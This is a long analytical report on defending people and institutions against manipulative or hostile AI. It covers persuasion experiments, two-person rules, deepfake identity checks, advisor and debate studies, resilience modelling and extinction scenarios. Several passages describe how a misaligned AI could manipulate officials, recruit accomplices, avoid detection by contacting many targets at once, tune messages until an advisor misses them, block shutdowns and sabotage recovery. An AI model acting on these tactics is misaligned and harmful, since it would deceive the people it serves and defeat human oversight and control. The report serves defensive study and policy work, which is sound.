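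Apparent evidence can also persuade people of false things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The gap between the two effects was well within the range of chance. Participants rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial. The researchers judged about nine in ten of the theories to be false in their own fact-check.

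Truth had other advantages. Sixteen percent of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. When the AI corrected its false claims in a second conversation, belief in the theory fell below its original level. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Arguments against the theory made people much less willing to share posts that supported it, while arguments for it had little effect on sharing. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, which would slow the spread of falsehoods.

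The corrections worked under ideal conditions. Everyone received one immediately, from a source they had just been talking to. In a public debate, rival parties and their AIs can provide something similar. But an attacker that controls the channel, for example by running the assistant people use to look things up, can leave the correction out.

Checking a claim also takes much longer than making one. In the 2026 contest with the debaters, AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At three minutes each, checking them all would take nearly two hours. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods unaided. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and how much participants thought the speaker had made things up. Personal AI advisors could do some of the checking.

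Even a perfect fact-checker would miss an argument that misleads with true statements. An AI can truthfully list a company's three accidents and leave out that its competitors had thirty. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, but it still raised belief in them by 4.6 points. This instruction is a useful safeguard for ordinary products, but a misaligned AI would have no reason to follow it.

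The experiments are also weak evidence about emotional bonds, because the participants were strangers to the AI and spoke to it for minutes. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend, and its replies had encouraged him. The case shows that a chatbot may give somebody with such a plan support that no friend would, but not that it can turn an ordinary person into an assassin, since the idea seems to have been his own.

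Truth probably has some advantage in an open debate where both sides can speak and people have time to check claims. In a private conversation with one official, no rival is there to answer the attacker. The attacker may not even need to deceive the official, because a bribe or a threat to publish real secrets can also work.

### One success among fifty officials

Suppose 50 officials can each carry out a dangerous action alone, such as releasing an AI's weights, and the attacker has a 2 percent chance of winning over each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it wins over at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Now suppose the officials are divided into 25 fixed pairs, and the action requires both members of a pair. The chance of winning over both members of a given pair is 0.02², or 0.04 percent, and the chance of winning over at least one pair is about 1 percent.

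| Who can carry out the action | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| Any one of 50 officials | 64% |
| Any two officials who agree | 26% |
| Both members of one of 25 fixed pairs | 1% |

Most of the protection comes from assigning officials to fixed pairs in advance. If they can choose their partners, two corrupted people anywhere in the organization can find each other, or the AI can introduce them.

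These numbers change greatly if the officials' decisions are not independent. In the extreme case, the AI has a 2 percent chance of finding an argument that works on every official, and otherwise none of them gives in. The chance of success is then 2 percent under every rule in the table, so a second person adds no protection. Something close to this could happen if all the officials rely on the same corrupted AI for advice or believe the same forged order from above.

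An official whom the AI has won over can also recruit their partner. If this works one time in five, the AI's chance of success with 25 fixed pairs rises from 1 percent to about 19 percent. Recruitment may work more often between colleagues who have come to trust each other over years of working together.

Officials who resist can help the defense by reporting the attempt. If the AI approaches them one after another and each failed attempt has a 20 percent chance of exposing and ending the campaign, its chance of finding at least one accomplice drops from 64 percent to about 9 percent. An AI with many copies could avoid this by approaching all 50 at once. It could also start with the officials it expects to sympathize, who may each be far more than 2 percent likely to help.

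### Two-person rules

An attacker who persuades an insider is still limited by what that insider can do. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient and found a lawyer for it. Google's reviewers disagreed, and the company put him on leave. LaMDA was not a capable attacker with a plan, but the case shows that one convinced employee inside an AI company may achieve little if others have to agree.

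A two-person rule requires a second person's consent before someone can take a sensitive action. Crews that launch US nuclear missiles work under one, and the National Security Agency announced one for its system administrators after Edward Snowden copied its files in 2013. Such rules often don't cover the person in charge. The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, so the rule protects against a rogue crew but not a deceived president.

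The effectiveness of two-person rules is hard to measure because successful ones leave no incident to count. In a laboratory bribery game that the economist Vera Schickora ran in 2011, adding a second decision-maker increased corruption. The partners discussed their decision, and arguments for taking the money tended to win. A game with students and small sums is a poor model of a missile crew, but it suggests that the second person should check the facts separately before the two talk. It would also help if the two came from different departments and used different AI systems.

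Requiring two people also makes an action easier to block. If shutting down an AI takes two signatures, the attacker can prevent the shutdown by winning over either person. If it has a 2 percent chance with each, its chance of blocking the shutdown is about 4 percent, twice as high as with a single signer. Organizations should therefore require two people for dangerous actions, such as copying weights or mixing a restricted chemical, but let any one of several people trigger an emergency stop. The stop has to be easy to reverse, because an attacker could trigger it by deceiving just one of them.

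### Checking who is speaking

Many manipulations depend on the victim believing that a request comes from someone else. Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the first message, but the call removed the doubt. The call failed as an independent check on the message because the attackers had set it up.

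A real second channel is one the employee chooses, such as a phone number from the company's own directory or a walk to the next office. Shared knowledge can serve the same purpose. Later in 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call in a convincing imitation of the chief executive's voice. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. An AI that had read the company's messages might have known the answer, so face-to-face contact is safer for the most important decisions. None of these checks helps if the AI has manipulated the real chief executive into making the request.

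Digital signatures can automate part of the checking. The sender signs a message or video with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether it has changed since. Content Credentials, an industry standard, uses signatures to record the origin and editing history of an image or video. A signature cannot show that the content is true, and an intruder who steals the secret key can sign anything as its owner.

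The larger problem so far is that provenance information doesn't reach viewers. When the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms in October 2025, only one told users it wasn't real. Signatures are more practical inside an institution, which can require them on every order and teach its staff to ignore anything unsigned. The public can't ignore everything unsigned, because most genuine photographs and videos have no signature.

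Some governments also want chatbots to disclose that they are AI. People may reasonably want to know this, but knowing it does little to protect them from persuasion. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the same model introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human, and it persuaded both groups equally well, even after five weeks. Costello and colleagues warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points for participants who weren't warned. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

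Labels may have more effect before a conversation starts, because people can then decline to have it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,600 people in the United States and the UK judged the prospect of being contacted by a campaign through either a person or a chatbot. If people dislike the idea of talking to a chatbot, campaigns that disclose theirs will reach fewer of them. A hostile AI would leave the label off, so disclosure rules protect people from it only if people also become wary of strangers who cannot prove they are human.

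## Personal AI advisors as protection against manipulation

A more ambitious proposal than labels and signatures is to give everyone their own AI that reads what reaches them and helps them judge it. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin argues for an AI that runs on people's own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. It could be somewhat weaker than the persuader because the person and the AI would work together. Barten and Martin also count AI support for human decisions among their three pillars of defense.

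Kokotajlo replied that in one ending of AI 2027, nobody ever works out how to make an AI this loyal. The whole case for advisors depends on that loyalty, and every defender AI in the contest is assumed to have it.

### Filter, checker, opponent and delegate

An advisor could do four different jobs, which need different access and powers.

| Job | What the advisor does | What it must see | What it must be allowed to do |
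|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Holds back suspicious messages | Everything that arrives, before the person reads it | Delay or hide messages |
| Checker | Checks claims and identities, and warns of manipulation | The whole conversation and outside sources | Send the person private notes |
| Opponent in debate | Argues against whatever the persuader wants | The persuader's arguments and the evidence on both sides | Take up the person's time |
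| Delegate | Replies, buys or refuses on the person's behalf | The person's messages, aims and accounts | Act with the person's authority |

A person can overrule a checker when it makes a mistake. Mistakes by a filter or a delegate are harder to correct, because the person never sees a message the filter has blocked, and the delegate may already have sent money.

A loyal advisor protects its owner only if three more things are true:

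- It sees the manipulation.
- It is capable enough to recognize what it sees.
- The person listens to it.

If these three conditions hold 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time, independently of each other, the advisor stops only about a third of manipulation attempts.

### An AI with a hidden goal, with and without an advisor

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether an AI advisor can protect people from a manipulative AI. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to open to a coding program, which business strategy to present and where to invest. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or selling a fund with high broker fees. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private notes but could not block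 anything.

The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the tasks. In the hiring task it fell by only 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which AI models played the people. Without a warden, the manipulator succeeded in 34.7 percent of these conversations. Its success rate fell to 13.5 percent with a warden no more capable than the target, and to 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. The weaker warden provided most of the benefit, which suggests that an advisor may not have to be nearly as capable as the manipulator.

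This may not remain true as the gap grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 2025 Engels and colleagues tested several ways for weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones, and all of them worked less well as the stronger system improved. A capable attacker could also download a popular advisor and test messages on it until it found wording that the advisor didn't flag. Running the advisor on the owner's device protects privacy, but it makes this testing easier if anyone can get the same model.

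### What false alarms cost

The warden sometimes warned people about honest AIs too, and people advised by an honest AI made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with the warden than without it. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook a discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the decision. In the investment task, it described advice to seek the highest expected return as possible manipulation. Some of the other cases counted as failures were harmless, because participants offered the honest AI a single file when it had asked for a whole folder.

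Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. Let m be the share of conversations that are manipulative. If a good decision lost to a false alarm is as bad as one lost to manipulation, the warden helps on balance when:

35.0 × m > 8.6 × (1 − m)

This requires more than about 20 percent of conversations to be manipulative. In the experiment, 50 percent were. If only one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, then in 1,000 conversations the warden prevents 3.5 bad decisions and spoils about 85 good ones. The warden would still be worth having if the average manipulation did more than 24 times as much harm as the average false alarm. That is plausible for a bank transfer or a request for a password, but much less so for a choice of restaurant. An advisor that speaks up only before high-stakes or irreversible decisions would therefore do better than one that comments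 on everything.

Of the four tasks, the file-access task also most resembles a scam, since the AI tried to talk people into opening their home directory. The warden lowered the AI's success on this task by 39 points. Google's Pixel phones already offer a narrow checker of this kind, which analyzes a call on the device and warns the owner if it resembles a scam.

### Warnings that people barely notice

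*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested how an advisor should deliver its warnings. In the study, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that was scripted to manipulate them on 10 of its 28 turns. For example, it flattered them, or described one hotel warmly and its competitor in a single plain sentence. In two of the five groups, a cartoon dog barked and showed a warning whenever a separate AI detected manipulation.

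People who received no help followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative suggestions, while people given warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7 percent. Half of the first group picked a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of the second. Making people type a reply before they could continue did not help further. That group followed 63.0 percent, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups' rates.

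Warnings changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings did not make flagging more common. Each group had only 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

For each person, the detector missed about one of the ten manipulative turns and raised about four false alarms over the 18 honest ones, measured against the script. About a third of its warnings were false, yet people still benefited from them. It would have made a poor filter, because it would have withheld almost a quarter of the chatbot's honest replies.

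The sessions lasted less than an hour. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people stop paying attention to repeated warnings, though changing how the warnings look slows this down. An advisor that reads 100 messages a day and wrongly flags 1 percent of them would raise about one false alarm a day. People can also trust an advisor too much. In another study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, a faulty monitor led people away from accurate information.

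### How much a written notice achieves

A much simpler measure may work almost as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with an AI that tried to change their minds. Some of them first read a few sentences saying that such systems can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. This notice reduced attitude change by 48 percent (plausible range 37 to 60 percent). Telling people which position the AI would argue for added no measurable protection. The notice did not significantly lower people's trust in AI in general.

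Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, such as belief in a conspiracy theory, than for political attitudes, where both sides usually have reasonable arguments. They didn't test whether the notice makes people resist an honest persuader just as much.

The notice achieved nearly the same proportional reduction as the warden, which prevented 54 percent of the manipulator's successes. One experiment measured opinions and the other measured decisions, so they don't show that the methods are equally good. But in the simulations with AI targets, instructing the target to be skeptical worked better than some of the wardens. An advisor that reads all of a person's messages should have to outperform a simple notice.

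Inoculation, or prebunking, means teaching people about manipulative techniques before they encounter them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that this training helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, learning to recognize emotional manipulation did not make people better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. In the Paris experiment, a briefing beforehand lowered compliance to about 60 percent, but the difference could be due to chance.

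### Two AIs arguing in front of a person

If an AI advisor always argues the other side, the user can hear both cases and judge, and the advisor doesn't have to decide whether the persuader is honest. AI safety researchers have studied this arrangement since 2018 as a way for people to supervise more knowledgeable AI systems.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two AI debaters with access to the text argued for different answers and could show verified quotations from it. People answered 60 percent of the questions correctly without help, 78 percent after hearing a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88 percent after a debate.

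In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive. This lowered the judges' accuracy when there was one speaker and raised it when there were two. If the same is true of people, an opposing speaker becomes more valuable as persuaders improve.

Later experiments used questions closer to real disputes and found smaller gains. The table shows how accurate human judges were before and after they heard the AIs.

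| Experiment | Questions | With two debaters | With one AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Claims about COVID-19 | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Little-known scientific and technical developments | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

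Rahman and colleagues also found that when a lone AI argued against a correct judgment, people kept that judgment only about half the time.

Participants in the 2026 experiment chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Debate therefore moved them from worse than chance to slightly better than chance. The 2024 figure of 88 percent was probably higher in part because judges had verified quotations, which they could rely on no matter who was speaking. An advisor may thus help more by finding a document its owner can check than by arguing well.

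AI judges benefited less consistently from debate than people did. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. An advisor that judges the debate itself and reports only the winner would lose some of the benefit.

In these experiments, both debaters ran on the same model, so the results don't show what happens when the persuader is much stronger than the advisor. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a theoretical obstacle called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which one debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute, such as a long chain of plausible steps with one error that is very hard to find. A newer set of debate rules avoids the problem for questions that split cleanly into smaller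 ones, but many personal decisions don't split that way.

Debate also takes time. The COVID-19 sessions lasted about 11 minutes each, which is reasonable before someone signs a contract but not for every message.

### True statements, trusted friends and slow campaigns

A manipulator that says only true things can pass every fact-check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model of debate in which a debater has to report its estimates accurately enough to win, but can still shift each report slightly within the permitted error. The debater can use these shifts to reveal information about an unrelated matter without lowering its chance of winning, and the amount revealed grows with the number of rounds. The model measures what a transcript reveals, not what a listener comes to believe, but it shows that a speaker still has considerable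 freedom in what it reveals when the verdict is correct.

A manipulator can mislead by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose there are 100 equally strong facts about a politician, 50 favorable and 50 unfavorable, and each should shift the odds that she is honest by a factor of 1.1, so that together they cancel out. If a manipulator mentions only 30 of the favorable ones, a listener who starts at 50 percent and takes them for a fair sample ends up about 95 percent sure that she is honest, because 1.1³⁰ is about 17. An opponent could restore the balance by presenting 30 unfavorable facts, but it would have to know them. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for deviations that persist over many rounds, and an advisor could look for a consistent slant across a whole conversation.

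Manipulation through friends and family is harder to detect. If an AI convinces someone's sister and she repeats its argument over dinner, that person's advisor doesn't hear it. If she sends the argument as a message, it passes the identity check because she wrote it, and she believes what she says. The sister's own advisor has a better chance of catching the attempt. The two advisors could exchange warnings, but this would reveal to one person what the other has been reading.

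The warden in the 2026 experiment saw every word the manipulator wrote. If half of all attempts had come through channels the warden couldn't see, the manipulator's average success rate would have been about 48 percent instead of 30 percent.

A campaign that lasts months can consist of messages that are each harmless on their own. To notice it, the advisor would need a long memory and a record of its owner's past views. It could then point out, for example, that the owner's view of a colleague had changed since March and that most of the reasons came from one source. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and a record this intimate would be valuable to anyone who stole it. None of these experiments exposed people to a manipulator for longer than a few conversations.

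### An AI that answers for its owner

An AI delegate protects its owner from a persuader by never letting the two talk, but the persuader can then try to manipulate the delegate instead. *LLM Wardens* gives some indication of how often this might succeed, because its simulated targets were AI models making decisions while talking with a manipulator. They gave in about a third of the time on average, with rates ranging from under 10 to over 90 percent depending on the task and the models. These targets were mostly small models, and stronger ones might resist better.

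A second AI watching the conversation cut the manipulator's success rate to 12.3 percent, so a delegate should have a second AI watching its conversations too. A delegate is also safer with narrow powers. One that can decline invitations and pay bills of up to $50 is a much less attractive target than one that can sign contracts. For larger decisions, it could collect the offers and leave the choice to its owner.

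### Many people with the same few advisors

If most people use one of three or four advisors, a message that deceives one advisor gets past the defenses of perhaps a hundred million people at once. An attacker that corrupted the advisor's updates would do even better, because it would control the source of advice those people trusted most.

People could lower this risk by consulting advisors built on different models rather than several copies of one advisor. Carro and colleagues' multi-judge tests, in which panels of seven AI judges discussed a debate they had read, support this. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent when the judges ran on different models, but accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, when all seven ran on the same model. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to adopt one.

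Commercial pressure could also make advisors less useful. A company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to make its advisor pleasant, and people are bad at resisting flattery. In the Paris experiment, participants followed 77 percent of the suggestions that came with a compliment and flagged only 4 percent of the compliments as manipulative. An advisor that avoids annoying its owner would be least useful when the owner is already half persuaded. Commissions would give a company a reason to have its advisor steer people's purchases. In a shopping study cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of people noticed that an assistant was promoting sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the promotion's effect.

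A filter could also cut users off from views they dislike, especially if it learns from what they skip. To reduce this risk, it could keep everything it held back in a folder and regularly show users a sample, including messages from people who disagree with them.

Some people will have no advisor, or will switch theirs off. Protecting most of the population still helps a lot in a vote, but much less when the attacker needs only one person. If 50 officials can each release an AI's weights alone, and each has a 2 percent chance of giving in, the attacker has a 64 percent chance of winning over at least one. If advisors halve each official's chance of giving in, the attacker's chance falls to about 40 percent, or about 45 percent if ten of the officials have no advisor. To lower it to 5 percent, advisors would have to cut each official's chance about twentyfold, far more than any experiment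 has shown. Organizations with such officials would still need rules that no single person can override.

### A harder test

The experiments so far used manipulators that ran for a few minutes on one channel. A better test would use the strongest persuader available and give it weeks, several channels and a copy of the advisor to practice against. It would include honest AIs in realistic proportions, so that false alarms were given their proper weight. It would also need a group that received only a written notice, to show whether an advisor that reads private messages adds any protection beyond the notice.

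Such a test would have to be much larger. If a notice reduced the manipulator's success rate to 40 percent and an advisor reduced it to 30 percent, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The manipulator would also have to pursue harmless goals, such as getting people to choose a worse hotel, because no ethics committee would approve a test in which it tried to take their savings.

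## Resilience: surviving attacks that are not prevented

Advisors, patches and air filters all let some attacks through, so defenders also have to survive the ones that succeed. Resilience is the ability to maintain vital functions during an attack and recover afterward. It helps even when prevention and early detection have failed. For example, a hospital can use paper records to keep treating patients after an intruder wipes its computers.

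Harm tolerance is the amount of damage a society can take and still be able to recover. It matters for the one-success argument because a single success leads to lasting defeat only if it does more damage than society can tolerate. An attacker that can destroy a tenth of a country's power supply at a time has to succeed repeatedly, faster than people can make repairs, but one with a pathogen that could kill most people still needs only one release.

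### Avoidance, defense and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues want societies to adapt to AI as well as restrict it. They describe harm as a chain of events in which developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Societies can respond with avoidance, which makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defense, which keeps that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards.

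One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff. The company can make this harder by hiding its employees' contact details. It can defend itself by training them and limiting who may open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers. These don't undo a theft, but they make the stolen files less useful, because the buyer cannot be sure which designs work.

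Remedies exist for larger harms too. Hospitals can install backup power, and cities can practice restarting the grid. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections. A rerun could also remedy a manipulated vote if the attacker did not control the courts or the count.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting to the next one. Its "resist" category includes DNA screening and other measures that count as prevention here. The table gives some of the report's examples for the other three.

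| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack | AI-generated deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb | Quarantine and contact tracing | Separated networks, with backup systems for critical work | Labeling synthetic content as it appears |
| Recover | Stockpiled vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Restoring systems from offline backups | Notifying the people who saw the false content |
| Adapt | Stronger international biosecurity rules | Incident reports and incentives for better security | Legal liability for undisclosed synthetic content |

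These examples come from threats that did not involve AI. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well such measures would work against threats that involve AI.

### What recovery depends on

The speed of recovery depends on the essential part that takes longest to replace. Staff may be able to restore a program from a backup within hours. Manufacturers usually build large power transformers to order, and a utility may wait two to four years for a new one. An attacker that destroyed many transformers could therefore cause a much longer blackout than one that erased the same utilities' computers. Spare transformers shorten the wait, but only if they fit the site and the roads or railways can still carry them, since each can weigh hundreds of tons.

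People can operate equipment by hand for a while if an attack disables the computers. In December 2015 hackers entered the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours, although the control centers took months to return to normal. A more automated grid may have fewer manual switches and fewer employees who know how to use them. Water companies face the same problem with pumps and valves.

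Reserves give people time to make repairs. Finland stores enough grain for at least six months of normal consumption, so a crop disease or a halt in shipping would not immediately cause hunger there. Stocks of medicines and respirators serve the same purpose in an epidemic. But a central warehouse is of little use if the attack has also stopped fuel deliveries or payments, so some supplies have to be close to the people who need them.

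One system's recovery often depends on another's. Bengio and colleagues mention that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because airline employees could not get to work by road or rail. Rehearsals can reveal such dependencies if the organizers switch off the phones and the network, since a rehearsal coordinated by email cannot show whether the plan works without email.

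### A blackout and a ransomware attack

On April 28, 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Engineers restarted them section by section, using electricity from France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. Portugal's transmission grid was running again after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16. A modern country can therefore restart its whole grid within a day, at least when, as here, most of the equipment is intact, neighboring countries still have power, and nobody is trying to stop the engineers.

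Recovery took much longer after a ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service on May 14, 2021. Hospitals canceled appointments and went back to paper records. The criminals gave the health service a decryption key six days later, without payment, yet it needed until September to restore nearly all its servers and programs. Staff had to check and clean thousands of machines before they could trust them. An AI trying to prolong the disruption would have no reason to hand over a key, so its victims would need usable backups.

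### How many attacks a society can absorb

A simple model shows how the speed of repair affects whether a society can survive repeated attacks. Suppose a society's capacity to provide power, food, healthcare and other essentials starts at 100. Each successful attack removes 10 points, and repairs add 5 points a month until capacity is back at 100. If an attack succeeds every two months, society finishes repairing the damage just before the next one and can continue this way indefinitely. If an attack succeeds every month, capacity falls by a net 5 points a month and reaches 60 after eight months.

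In general, if each attack does damage d and repairs restore r per month, society keeps up only if successful attacks are at least this many months apart:

d / r

If an attacker makes one attempt a month, defenders have to stop only half of the attacks for repairs to match the average damage. Stopping half would be hopeless if one success were enough to put society beyond recovery. But suppose society loses the ability to recover only once capacity falls below 50. An attacker that succeeds every month then needs ten successes to reach that point, so defenders have nine months after the first success to find and stop the attacker.

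The table varies the assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured a society's capacity on such a scale.

| Successful attacks | Repairs | Capacity after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| One every two months | 5 points a month | 100 |
| One every two months | None | 60 |
| One every month | 5 points a month | 60 |
| One every month | None | 20 |
| One every month | 5% of remaining capacity a month | 47 |
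| One every month, each doing 10% less damage than the last | 5 points a month | 83 |

Repairs probably slow as capacity falls, because repair crews also need electricity, food and transport. If repairs restore only 5 percent of the remaining capacity each month, they eventually can't keep up with even one attack every two months. Capacity declines slowly at first, but drops below 50 within three and a half years.

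If defenders adapt, learning enough from each attack to make the next one 10 percent less damaging, capacity falls to a low of about 83 after seven months and then starts to rise.

### Attacks on recovery itself

Preventing repairs can be as effective as doubling the number of attacks. In the model, an attacker that succeeds every two months and blocks all repairs reduces capacity to 60 in eight months, the same as an attacker that succeeds every month but does not block repairs. An attacker that understands this will target backups, spare parts and repair crews.

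Human attackers already try to hinder recovery. In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the hackers erased operators' computers and damaged the software of devices needed to control the substations remotely. They also interfered with backup power at control centers and flooded a telephone line so that customers could not report outages. In Nevada, the intruder deleted backup volumes before releasing the ransomware.

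Defenders can keep what they need for recovery separate from the systems they would have to restore. They can store backups in several places, print the restart instructions, and divide spare parts among several warehouses. Secrecy involves a trade-off. An attacker could use a public list of spare transformers to choose what to destroy first, but a plan that only three people know may fail if nobody can reach them.

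An attacker that survives can also watch the recovery, learn which engineers, suppliers and radio channels mattered, and attack those next time. Until defenders have removed the attacker, it may therefore be too optimistic to assume that each attack will do less damage than the last.

### Living without the attacker's infrastructure

Resilience can also make an emergency shutdown of infrastructure a usable option for defenders. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends preparing society for the harm from such a shutdown as well as the harm the AI causes directly. If hospitals, water plants and food suppliers can work for two weeks without the internet, the government can consider switching it off for that long, but if they would fail within a day, a shutdown might do more harm than the AI.

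The paper calls resilience neglected and considers it more tractable than slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment, which is technically uncertain. The claim about tractability is convincing for generators and paper records, but running a whole country without its main networks is much harder. The paper notes that the public does not know whether existing plans would survive such a loss.

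In the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had already spread so widely. They named three priorities for preparation: more resilient critical infrastructure, a detailed response plan, and the ability to analyze AI systems and cyberattacks quickly.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

RAND's 2025 study considers the most extreme test of resilience, whether an AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American, Vermeer explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They did not assess whether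 an AI would try to cause extinction.

Nuclear war did not meet the standard, because some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries possess. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

Pathogens were a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100 percent lethality. The AI's main difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

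Ordinary climate change also fell short, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The AI would have to organize the production of these gases without international monitors stopping it.

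The team's original hypothesis therefore did not fully hold, although Vermeer considers all the extinction scenarios immensely difficult to carry out. This is in large part because people would adapt by isolating themselves, moving or finding new ways to live. But survival of the species is a very low standard for resilience. The 800,000 survivors of a pandemic could not run today's hospitals, power grids or chip factories, and many might die once those failed.

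Survivors can also rebuild only if the attacker lets them. The discussion in Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND includes the argument that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. Human adaptability then helps much less, because the attacker can interrupt every attempt to rebuild.

### Does complexity erode resilience?

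In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim gives a reason to doubt that modern societies are as resilient as earlier ones. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Nobody would have to intend the collapse, so changing people's motives or policing them better would not prevent it.

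The argument starts with systems that need every one of their components. If component i fails with probability Fᵢ, and the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails is:

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

Manheim compares old and modern farms. Suppose, for illustration, that a farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and each had a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. The farm would have about a 6 percent chance of failing. A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, computer chips, remote servers and much else. With 50 requirements at 2 percent each, the chance rises to about 64 percent. This overstates the danger, because real farms can often find substitutes. A farmer who lost a horse, for example, could borrow one from a neighbor. But a failed server can affect all the neighbors at once, so they may be unable to help.

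Companies often don't know about such shared dependencies. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed a pigment factory, car manufacturers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint had bought from it. Manheim also argues that moderate spending on reliability can make matters worse. Failures become rarer, so companies build larger and more closely connected systems, and the next failure is bigger. By then the companies may have thrown out the old equipment and lost the workers who knew how to use it.

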